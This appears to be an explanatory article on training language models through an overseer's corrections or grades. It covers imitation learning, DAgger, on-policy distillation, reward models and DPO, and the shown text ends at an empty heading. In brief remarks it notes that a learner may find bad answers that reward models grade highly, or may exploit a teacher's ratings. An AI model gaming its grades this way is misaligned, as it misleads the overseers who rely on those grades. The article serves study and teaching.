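# Correcting or grading: two ways for an overseer to train an AI system

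## What is the difference between correcting an action and grading it?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks the way people want. This later training relies on an overseer, who may be a person or another model, to signal which behaviour is good or bad. The model being trained is the learner. When the learner does something the overseer dislikes, the overseer can correct the action by supplying the one the learner should have taken, or grade the action and leave the learner to find a better one.

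Developers use both. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three-step recipe that was standard around the time ChatGPT came out. The model first imitates roughly 10,000 answers, mostly written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and finally the model trains on grades derived from those comparisons. Recipes have since grown much longer, but they still start with imitation and then use some kind of grading.

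An overseer could supply a correction, such as the right date for a meeting, without reading the learner's answer, because the right date is the same whatever the learner wrote. A grade, however, is meaningful only together with the answer it evaluates.

Researchers describe this using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. A state is the situation the learner faces, an action is what it does there, and a policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and a sensible policy turns it on below 70°F. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model is the policy. An assistant that works through several steps, calling tools and reading the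 results, takes an action at each step, and its state is the full record of the task so far.

### An email with two faults

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell a client, Ms Okafor, when the project review is. The assistant searches the calendar and finds an old entry for Tuesday 12 May and a newer one for Thursday 14 May. It opens the old entry and drafts: "Hey! Project review's on Tuesday 12 May, catch you there!" The date is wrong and the tone is too casual for a client. The overseer's feedback could take any of six forms.

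| Form | What the overseer supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete email of their own, from scratch: "Dear Ms Okafor, the project review will take place on Thursday 14 May. Kind regards" | What was wrong with the learner's draft, or whether anything was |
| Correction | The right next step for the learner's situation: with the old entry open, go back and open the newer one | How much harm the wrong step did, and whether some other step would have served |
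| Edit | The learner's draft with a formal greeting, the right date and no "catch you there" | Which change mattered most, and whether the untouched words were good or only tolerable |
| Critique | "The date comes from the old calendar entry, and the tone is too casual for a client." | The exact wording of a better email |
| Score | 2 out of 10, or a thumbs down | Where the fault lies, how many faults there are, and what would be better |
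| Preference label | A choice of a second draft, "Hey! Review's on Thursday 14 May!", over the first | Whether either draft is good enough to send, and why the second one won |

A demonstration and a correction can contain the same words, but they apply to different situations. An overseer who does the whole task from scratch opens the right calendar entry, so their example never includes the learner's situation, with the wrong entry open. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes demonstrations from most other feedback by whether the teacher has to carry out the task. When the task is one prompt and one answer, demonstrations and corrections are nearly the same, because the learner has taken no earlier steps that could have changed its situation.

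A score gives the least information about what was wrong. A 2 out of 10 could mean a wrong date, a wrong tone, both, or a misspelt name. A preference label also leaves out information, but the omission is easier to miss. Both drafts open with "Hey!", so the choice between them gives no information about tone, and training on many such pairs would not teach the learner to be more formal.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) place critiques between a pass-or-fail grade, which gives a single bit, and a demonstration, which gives a full solution, because a critique can "localize an error, name a violated constraint, or suggest a fix". A critique also usually takes less effort to write than a complete answer.

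The literature does not use these words consistently. Najar and Chetouani use "critique" for what the table calls a score, and *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) notes that its own field has no unified terminology. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the more careful classifications. It sorts feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe, by whether the feedback concerns something the learner really did or something hypothetical, and by how much behaviour it covers. In a written text, feedback can cover a single token (a word or part of a word), a sentence or the whole task.

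### Three choices behind every training method

Feedback changes a learner only once it has become a change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write several of the main training methods as a single formula. Leaving out an optional term that limits how far the model moves in one round, each method adjusts the parameters θ so as to maximise

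$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to action a in state s, and 𝔼 is an average over the training data. The method must specify where the states come from (p_s), where the actions come from (p_a), and how much weight each action gets (w). A positive weight makes the action more probable in that state, and a negative weight makes it less probable. The states, actions and weights stay fixed during an update, as in an ordinary dataset.

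In the email case, the states may come from the overseer's own runs, in which the newer calendar entry is open, or from the learner's runs, in which the old entry is often open. Training that uses what the learner produced is called on-policy. Researchers use the term loosely, and in work on preference training they also apply it to outputs from an earlier version of the model, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes. The action may be the overseer's "Thursday 14 May" or the learner's "Tuesday 12 May". The weight may be 1 in every case, or a number that reflects how good the action was. Li and colleagues classify four methods as follows.

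| Method | Whose situations | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Overseer's | Overseer's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning (policy gradient) | Learner's | Learner's | Advantage: how much better the action is than the learner's average action in that state |
| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Learner's | log π_teacher(a given s) − log π_learner(a given s) |
| DAgger | A mixture, with the learner's share growing | Overseer's | 1 |

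Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these. The model receives a prompt and the opening of the overseer's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that the overseer used, then does the same for the next one. The log-probability of a whole email is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training targets every word, including the sign-off. The context is always the overseer's text, so a model trained only on formal emails is never trained to continue one that it began with "Hey!".

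Reinforcement learning starts from the learner's own attempts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce its use on language models to a short loop: sample some prompts, have the model generate several responses to each, have an outside source label the responses good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. They point out that the update looks like supervised learning, except that the model wrote the outputs itself. In the simplest version, a good response has a weight of 1 and a bad one 0. More common versions subtract an average, so a worse-than-average response gets a negative weight and becomes less likely. Preference labels are usually used to train a reward model, which then supplies the scores.

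DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an older imitation learning algorithm. The overseer and the learner share control of each run, and at every state the overseer supplies the action they would have taken, even when the learner was in control. Li and colleagues revived it for software agents, and agents trained with it fixed more bugs than agents trained with the other three methods in their tests.

The remaining row is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model rates every token of the learner's output by the probability the teacher assigns to it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Supervised fine-tuning is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher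 grade each of the novice's own moves, from blunder to brilliant.

A small calculation shows how the choice of action and weight affects training. Suppose that, where the date goes, the learner gives "12" a probability of 0.7, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "13" a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are computed from raw numbers called logits, which for simplicity we assume training adjusts directly. Training on the overseer's "14" with weight 1 raises its logit by 0.8 and lowers those of "12" by 0.7 and "13" by 0.1. Training on the learner's own "12" with weight −1 lowers its logit by 0.3 and raises those of "14" by 0.2 and "13" by 0.1. The bad grade makes the learner's mistake less likely, but it also raises the logit of another wrong date, and the split between "14" and "13" depends only on the learner's starting probabilities.

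As Li and colleagues say, the formula does not make the methods equivalent, but it has a practical use. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built on the same principle. The system uses the same loss for ordinary text, demonstrations and the model's own graded outputs, but weights their tokens differently. If a quarter of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, each success gets a weight of 4 and each failure a weight of 0.

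Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning on scores differ in all three columns of the table, so when one beats the other, one can't tell from the result whether the gain came from grading or just from practice in the learner's own situations. DAgger, by contrast, combines the overseer's actions with situations that come partly from the learner. The overseer's actions can also be graded. For their supervised baseline, Li and colleagues had a teacher model attempt every training task and kept only the 684 runs whose code passed the tests, which amounts to giving those runs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

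### A difference of degree

Correction and grading overlap. An edit implies a judgement, because a user who thought the draft was fine would have sent it unchanged. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which also uses an email draft as its example, gets three signals from one edit. The edited text is a target to imitate, the pair of texts shows a preference for the edited version, and the amount of editing works as a score, where less editing is better.

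An overseer's correction can be reduced to a grade. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a method in which people correct a robot, but the training uses only the fact that they intervened and ignores what they did. Metz and colleagues' notation represents an instruction as a high reward value on the action the person supplied, so a correction becomes a high grade for an action the learner did not take.

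A correction also doesn't have to single out one right answer. If an overseer changes "Hey!" to "Dear Ms Okafor," then "Good morning, Ms Okafor," would presumably have been acceptable too. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) applies this idea to training robots by treating each correction as evidence about a set of desirable actions. This approach falls between copying an exact target and learning from pairwise preferences.

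Grades also become more like corrections as they get more fine-grained. Suppose the learner opens an email with "Hey", which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. On-policy distillation gives that token a weight of about −4.1. On another attempt the learner opens with "Dear", which it gives a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.8, so the weight is about +2.1. Neither weight gives the learner a corrected email, but with enough of them it learns the teacher's preferences at each point in the text, and training reaches its optimum exactly where the two models' probabilities match.

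Like a fine-grained grade, a pass-or-fail grade can become a correction if it is so strict that only one answer can pass. Davis and Recht describe a procedure in which a model generates answers until one exactly matches the answer in the dataset, then trains on that one. This maximises the same objective as ordinary supervised learning, though it is hopelessly slow, as they more or less admit.

The remaining difference is who has to come up with the right action. An overseer who corrects the learner supplies that action, while one who grades can reward it only after the learner has produced it at least once. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm helps if the model never produces a correct answer. Thinking Machines met a version of this problem when training an assistant on internal company documents, because a model that had never seen the documents gave the relevant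 tokens a probability of practically zero. In the email case, the learner already writes "Dear" one time in ten, so grades can reinforce it. But if the firm also required an eight-digit reference code at the top of every message, and the assistant had no way to look it up, the learner would have to guess the code by luck to earn a thumbs up, whereas an overseer making corrections could type it in.

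## Why does it matter whose mistakes the overseer corrects?

An overseer who can supply the right action still has to choose the situations in which to supply it. The easiest choice is to record the overseer doing the task and train the learner to copy the recordings. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and for language models it usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. But the recordings contain only situations that the overseer got into. An assistant that has opened the old calendar entry, as in the email case, has no example to copy, so it has to guess, and a bad guess can lead to an even less familiar situation. Covariate shift is this gap between the situations in a model's training data and the ones its own actions lead to.

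*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrates the problem with two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple model learned to predict the joystick position from the screen. The model kept falling off the track. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were very similar and showed little about getting back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the overseer was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the model trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

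### How errors build up

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the overseer's situations. Assume the worst about what follows, namely that after its first mistake the learner never finds its way back and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then ruins T steps, a first mistake at step 2 ruins T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of ruined steps is at most

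$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of T. Ross and colleagues give the bound as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε. Here J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the learner's policy and π* is the overseer's.

With a 1% error rate and a task of 100 steps, the learner would get one step wrong per run on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step. If it never recovers from a mistake, it ruins about 37 steps per run on average, and 37% of its runs (0.99 to the power of 100) have no mistakes. (The two figures agree only because T times ε is 1 here.) The sum above gives 50.5, which is too high because it ignores that a run can have only one first mistake. The T²ε bound gives 100, which is uninformative because the task has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors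 are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the learner ruins about 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of ruined steps.

Some problems come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. By his formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item can make about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it has to rely on its own outputs. But a misspelt word in an email does not usually ruin the rest, and for tasks like that the worst case is far too pessimistic.

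### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The overseer performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, makes mistakes, and reaches situations that the overseer would have avoided.
3. For every situation in those runs, the overseer supplies the action they would have taken there.
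4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

The overseer's actions in step 3 serve only as training examples, while the learner's actions determine where the run goes. The overseer can also control a share of the steps in early rounds, so that a weak learner does not fill the dataset with one useless situation. This helped slightly in the Mario experiment. Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 when the overseer's share began at 100% and halved every round, compared with 2,980 when the overseer gave up control after the first round. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

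Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one version of the learner satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon + O(1)$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the overseer takes over immediately afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine that the learner takes the first few steps of a run and the overseer finishes it. Now move the handover one step later. Only one action can change, the learner disagrees with the overseer there with probability ε, and a disagreement costs at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such moves, so the extra cost adds up to at most uTε.

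How much DAgger helps therefore depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the error rate is 1% over 100 steps. If the overseer could repair any mistake at a cost of 5, the extra cost is at most 5. If a single mistake can ruin the entire run, u is 100 and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying. DAgger would help a lot if an assistant tends to open the wrong calendar entry, because it can close the entry again in a step or two. It would help much less if the assistant sends Ms Okafor the wrong date, because the message cannot be unsent.

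The two bounds also use different error rates. For plain copying, ε is the learner's error rate in the overseer's situations. For DAgger, it is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected across rounds, which may well be higher because those situations are more varied. The proof relies on the retraining step having a property called no regret, which means that over many rounds, the learners' average error approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each learner's error is measured in the situations it reached itself, so at least one learner must do well in its own situations.

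In the kart game, the DAgger learner almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help with the next. Accuracy was 83.6% with plain copying and 85.5% with DAgger. The model still sees the image of the next letter, so an earlier mistake affects only a small part of its input, and there was less covariate shift to fix.

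### Some mistakes are worse than others

DAgger treats every disagreement with the overseer as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the overseer chooses to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner could therefore agree with the overseer most of the time by driving off the cliff at once.

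Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), assigns each action a cost. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, and then the overseer takes over and finishes the run. The action's score is the cost from that moment on, and the learner trains to pick actions with a low expected cost. AggreVaTe is a form of grading that needs an overseer who can do the task. Its basic form is also inefficient, because a whole run yields a score for one action, whereas DAgger gets a correction at every step.

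The score measures how well the overseer could do after the learner's action, which is misleading if the overseer is much better than the learner will ever be. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. A skilled overseer reaches the goal faster on the short road, so AggreVaTe trains the learner to take it. A learner that can't drive it well enough eventually falls off, though it could have managed the long road.

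People also find DAgger hard to use as written, since they have to state what they would do at every step while something else is in control. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the learner and takes over only when they think it is in trouble. The person steers back to safety and returns control, and their actions during the takeover become the new training data. This takes less effort and lets people act normally, since they are in control when they give their corrections. However, the person has to notice the trouble, and if they habitually step in late, the learner gets plenty of examples of how to recover but few of how to avoid trouble.

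### Can copying be enough?

For more than a decade, the usual reading of these results was that plain copying needs far more data than interaction does on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap can disappear. They prove that with n recorded demonstrations, the learner's expected reward falls short of the overseer's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

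with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable.

The proof compares whole runs. A learner's run and an overseer's run are alike until the first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether it is measured in the overseer's situations or the learner's. A disagreement can make a run worse by at most R. The older argument bounds the chance of any disagreement by T times the error rate per step, which introduces an extra factor of T. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly from the number of demonstrations. They also prove that no method, interactive or not,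 can improve on this growth with T for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Their result for copying needs four conditions:

- The overseer's policy is among those the learner can represent.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the ordinary loss for language models. Simply counting wrong actions is not enough.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not mean a larger set of policies to choose from.
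- The overseer is deterministic, which means that they always take the same action in the same situation.

Language models normally meet the second and third conditions. The others are more doubtful. A small student probably can't represent everything a much larger teacher does, and developers usually sample from the teacher with some randomness. If the overseer is random, the number of demonstrations can grow with T², although Foster and colleagues prove that interaction does not help in general even then. If the learner can't represent the overseer's policy, the outcome depends on how one measures the mismatch. With the usual error rate per step, the loss from copying can again include an extra factor of T. Foster and colleagues leave a full comparison with interactive methods in this case to future work.

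They tested the theory on a simulated walker and an Atari game, giving the learner the same network design as the overseer so that the first condition held. Longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between learner and overseer there. The gap did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings needing a more complex overseer.

Foster and colleagues also construct cases where interaction helps for reasons other than length. In one, the overseer's first step is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to repair in the second step. A learner limited to recordings has to master the first step, whereas a DAgger learner can get it wrong and learn the repair. Similarly, a calendar assistant might never learn how its teacher picks the right entry from a long list of search results, but it could learn to check the entry's age and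 go back.

Later studies of coding agents measured what happens when the student is weaker than its teacher. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two students trained on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had each model attempt 10 tasks 50 times, used an embedding model to turn the history of each run into a list of numbers, and measured how far the students' histories were from the teacher's at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This shows that the students drifted into different situations from the teacher, but it doesn't by itself show that they acted worse there.

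Li and colleagues, whose revival of DAgger the previous section introduced, measured behaviour more directly by comparing the student's token probabilities with the teacher's in contexts the student had reached. With supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. These results suggest that the older worry about covariate shift still applies to these students. They don't contradict the theorem, because its first and last conditions probably don't hold here.

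### On-policy distillation as a halfway case

In on-policy distillation, as in DAgger, the student produces the whole run, but the teacher only rates each token and doesn't replace any. On average, training on these ratings reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's in the contexts the student reaches.

Each rating covers a single token, whereas a grade for the whole email would cover the greeting and the date together. But the student has to write the right date before training can reward it directly, while in DAgger the teacher would supply the date. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which the companies behind closed models usually don't provide.

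On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning, but a student can sometimes exploit its teacher's ratings, or fail to learn from the teacher at all. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on maths with two different teachers. With a teacher of the same size that had gone through additional reinforcement learning, the student made up more than 80% of the difference between its performance and the teacher's. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's family, which scored slightly better than the first teacher, the student did not improve at all. They conclude that a teacher must have knowledge the student lacks and that the two must reason in similar ways. If they reason differently, it helps to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first.

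The length of the student's answer matters too. Training worked best when answers were limited to about 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable late on, and in the 15,000-token runs the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread backwards. Li, Zuo and colleagues also had the teacher continue the student's partial answers. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 0.02 higher after 16,000.

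So covariate shift can affect the overseer as well. A teacher reading a long, muddled answer is in a situation it would rarely have created itself, and its judgement may be less reliable as a result. This may not fully explain the shrinking advantage, because after 16,000 tokens even a perfect teacher might not be able to improve the student's answer much. Still, training in the learner's situations only works if the overseer knows what to do in them.

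### Three ways to train a coding agent on its own mistakes

Coding agents are a good test of this because they take dozens of steps, and an early mistake, such as editing the wrong file, can ruin everything after it. Li and colleagues trained student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. For most methods, they used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports with tests. They tested the students on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a bug in a real software project and pass hidden tests.

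In their version of DAgger, either the student or the teacher acts at each turn, chosen at random. They also tried a variant they call AggreVaTe-style, in which the student starts the run and the teacher finishes it. Only this handover comes from AggreVaTe. The student still copies the teacher's actions and gets no costs.

| Training | 4B student, tasks solved | 8B student, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
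| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement learning result is not a fair test of grading, because that run used only 293 tasks, an existing subset of moderate difficulty. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, since fine-tuning used 684 runs and DAgger collected up to 2,560. But Li and colleagues also compared the 4B students at equal numbers of training samples, on 100 of the test tasks. Fine-tuning peaked at 20% then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. The cleanest comparison is with on-policy distillation, which had the same training settings as DAgger. DAgger's lead there is 18 tasks out of 466 for the smaller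 student and 17 for the larger. A gap of that size could be partly luck, but it is in the same direction for both students.

Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to submit a fix at all. The untrained 4B student submitted one for only 52% of tasks, and the fine-tuned student for 98%. About 21% of the untrained student's submitted fixes solved the task, compared with about 23% after fine-tuning, 24% after on-policy distillation and 28% after DAgger. The extra submissions probably came from harder tasks, so these rates understate what fine-tuning achieved. Even so, DAgger is the only method here that clearly made the submitted fixes better.

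The student had little control during training. The teacher took every turn in the first round and 80% of turns in the second, and its share never fell below 60%. At 60%, the chance that the student takes ten turns in a row, starting from any given turn, is about 1 in 10,000. The students therefore trained mostly on small mistakes that the teacher could soon correct, and seldom on the long detours they would take alone. Li and colleagues wanted the teacher to act often partly because weak students acting alone often fail early, which leaves the teacher commenting on runs that can't be saved. After about 3,000 training samples, DAgger had reached 20% on the 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

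Lauffer and colleagues did let their students go on long detours. In their method, called on-policy expert corrections, the student works alone until a random turn between 0 and 30, and the teacher then finishes the task with no indication that another model began it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. Because the teacher finishes the task, the developer can test the resulting code and discard runs that fail. Single DAgger-style corrections don't allow this, because many of them are never carried out.

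Their 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. After training on 3,000 complete teacher runs it solved 36.0%, and after training on 2,000 complete runs and 961 takeovers it solved 40.0%. In early experiments, training on either kind of data alone did worse than mixing them. Comparisons with other groups' results are less certain, because a rival model whose developers reported 40.2% scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

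The most useful results may come from two changes to the training method. Normally, the student trained only on the teacher's part of each run, and its own turns served as context. When it also trained on its own turns, the score dropped to 31.8%, almost back to where it started, even though every run had ended in a working fix. The student benefited from practicing in situations it had reached itself, but not from copying the steps that led there. Removing a filter that excluded repetitive runs, such as those in which a model reads files over and over, lowered the score to 36.4%. Such runs can still pass the tests, so passing does not show that every step is worth copying.

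The method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the situations collected from the student go out of date as it learns, and the teacher's part of each run covers situations that the teacher itself reached. Training may also work better when the student acts for longer before the teacher takes over, though the evidence is thin. Training on takeovers from turns 0 to 6 gave 31.0%, and training on those from turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%, a difference of 8 tasks.

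### Errors that only show up later

A random takeover can come long after the decisive mistake, or before it. A person or model that watches for trouble may also step in too late, because many mistakes look harmless at the time. For example, opening the old calendar entry seems reasonable until the wrong date appears in the draft. This is less of a problem with DAgger, since the overseer corrects every step whether or not it looks wrong, but the overseer still has to know the right action without seeing how things turn out.

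In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student completes a task, and then the teacher reads the whole run. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest error and replaces that one step, and the student carries on from there. If the student goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next error in the same way. Only runs that end in success become training data, which gives some protection against bad corrections. In the email case, the teacher would go back to the moment when the assistant opened the old entry, correct that step, and let the assistant write the rest of the email itself.

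Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on a mixture of corrected student runs and runs by a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The student averaged 46.1 on eight benchmarks of maths and factual questions, compared with 43.0 when it was trained to copy complete teacher runs. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues keep most of the student's own steps in the training data. This evidently did no harm here, possibly because the teacher had checked those steps for errors, whereas tests only check the final code.

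Lyu and colleagues also argue that their method reduces the growth of errors from H(H − 1)/2 times ε to H times ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, that is a reduction from 49.5 to 1. But their measure counts wrong steps, not the damage they do, so a wrong step that wrecks the task counts the same as a harmless one. They also assume that the student has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. After deployment, there is no teacher to replace the student's first mistake. They describe the result as conditional and say the method does not eliminate compounding errors.

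The student still failed some tasks after five corrections. Fixing one step at a time had not produced a successful run for it to copy, so Lyu and colleagues kept some of these tasks for reinforcement learning, where the student could look for its own solution.

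## How does a grade change behaviour?

Unlike a correction, a grade doesn't give the learner an action to copy. To train on a grade, a developer has to convert it into a weight on something the learner wrote. The conversion differs between preference labels and scores.

### From preference labels to a reward model

Suppose an overseer reads thousands of pairs of draft emails and picks the better one each time. The developer wants to turn these choices into a number for any draft, including drafts that nobody has read. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality and that the overseer's choice depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

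$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, ≻ means "is preferred to", r is the hidden quality, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the answers are equal in quality, the overseer picks each one half the time. With a quality gap of 1, they pick the better answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Adding 10 to the quality of both answers leaves these probabilities the same, so preference labels can't show whether either answer is good enough to send.

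The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters φ to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the answer the overseer chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the draft the overseer chose and 2 to the one they rejected. It then assigns only a 27% probability to the choice the overseer made, so training pushes the first number up and the second down. Once the chosen draft is ahead by 3, this pair has little further effect. Over many pairs, the reward model picks up which features tend to win, such as a right date, and can then grade new drafts.

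The learner then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average grade of the learner's own answers. In the second, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner and that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers. It also keeps the learner near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, since a learner that moves further from the copy may find bad answers that get high grades.

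This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the assistant has three possible drafts.

| Draft | Reward | Probability before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey!", wrong date | 0 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| "Hey!", right date | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
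| "Dear Ms Okafor", right date | 3 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The best draft goes from rare to common, and a weaker penalty makes the shift larger. But the grade only multiplies the probability each draft already had. If the model would produce a required eight-digit reference code by chance once in 100 million attempts, a reward advantage of 3 with β = 1 raises the odds only about twentyfold, to roughly one in 5 million.

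### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term containing Z(x), which is hopeless to compute because it involves every possible answer. However, Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. The result is a loss that applies to the language model directly, called Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the grade h comes from the learner's own probabilities, with i standing for w (chosen) or l (rejected):

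$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big], \qquad h_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. The worse the model currently ranks the pair, the larger this weight is. With β = 1, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 if the model has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. In an experiment without this changing weight, the model degenerated.

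DPO is simpler because the learner doesn't have to write anything during training. In tests on summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as the standard reinforcement learning method or better. But its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less probable, and the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. The pairs also stay fixed while the learner changes. A reward model can grade the learner's current answers, although its grades may become less reliable as the learner drifts.

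### Scoring the learner's own attempts

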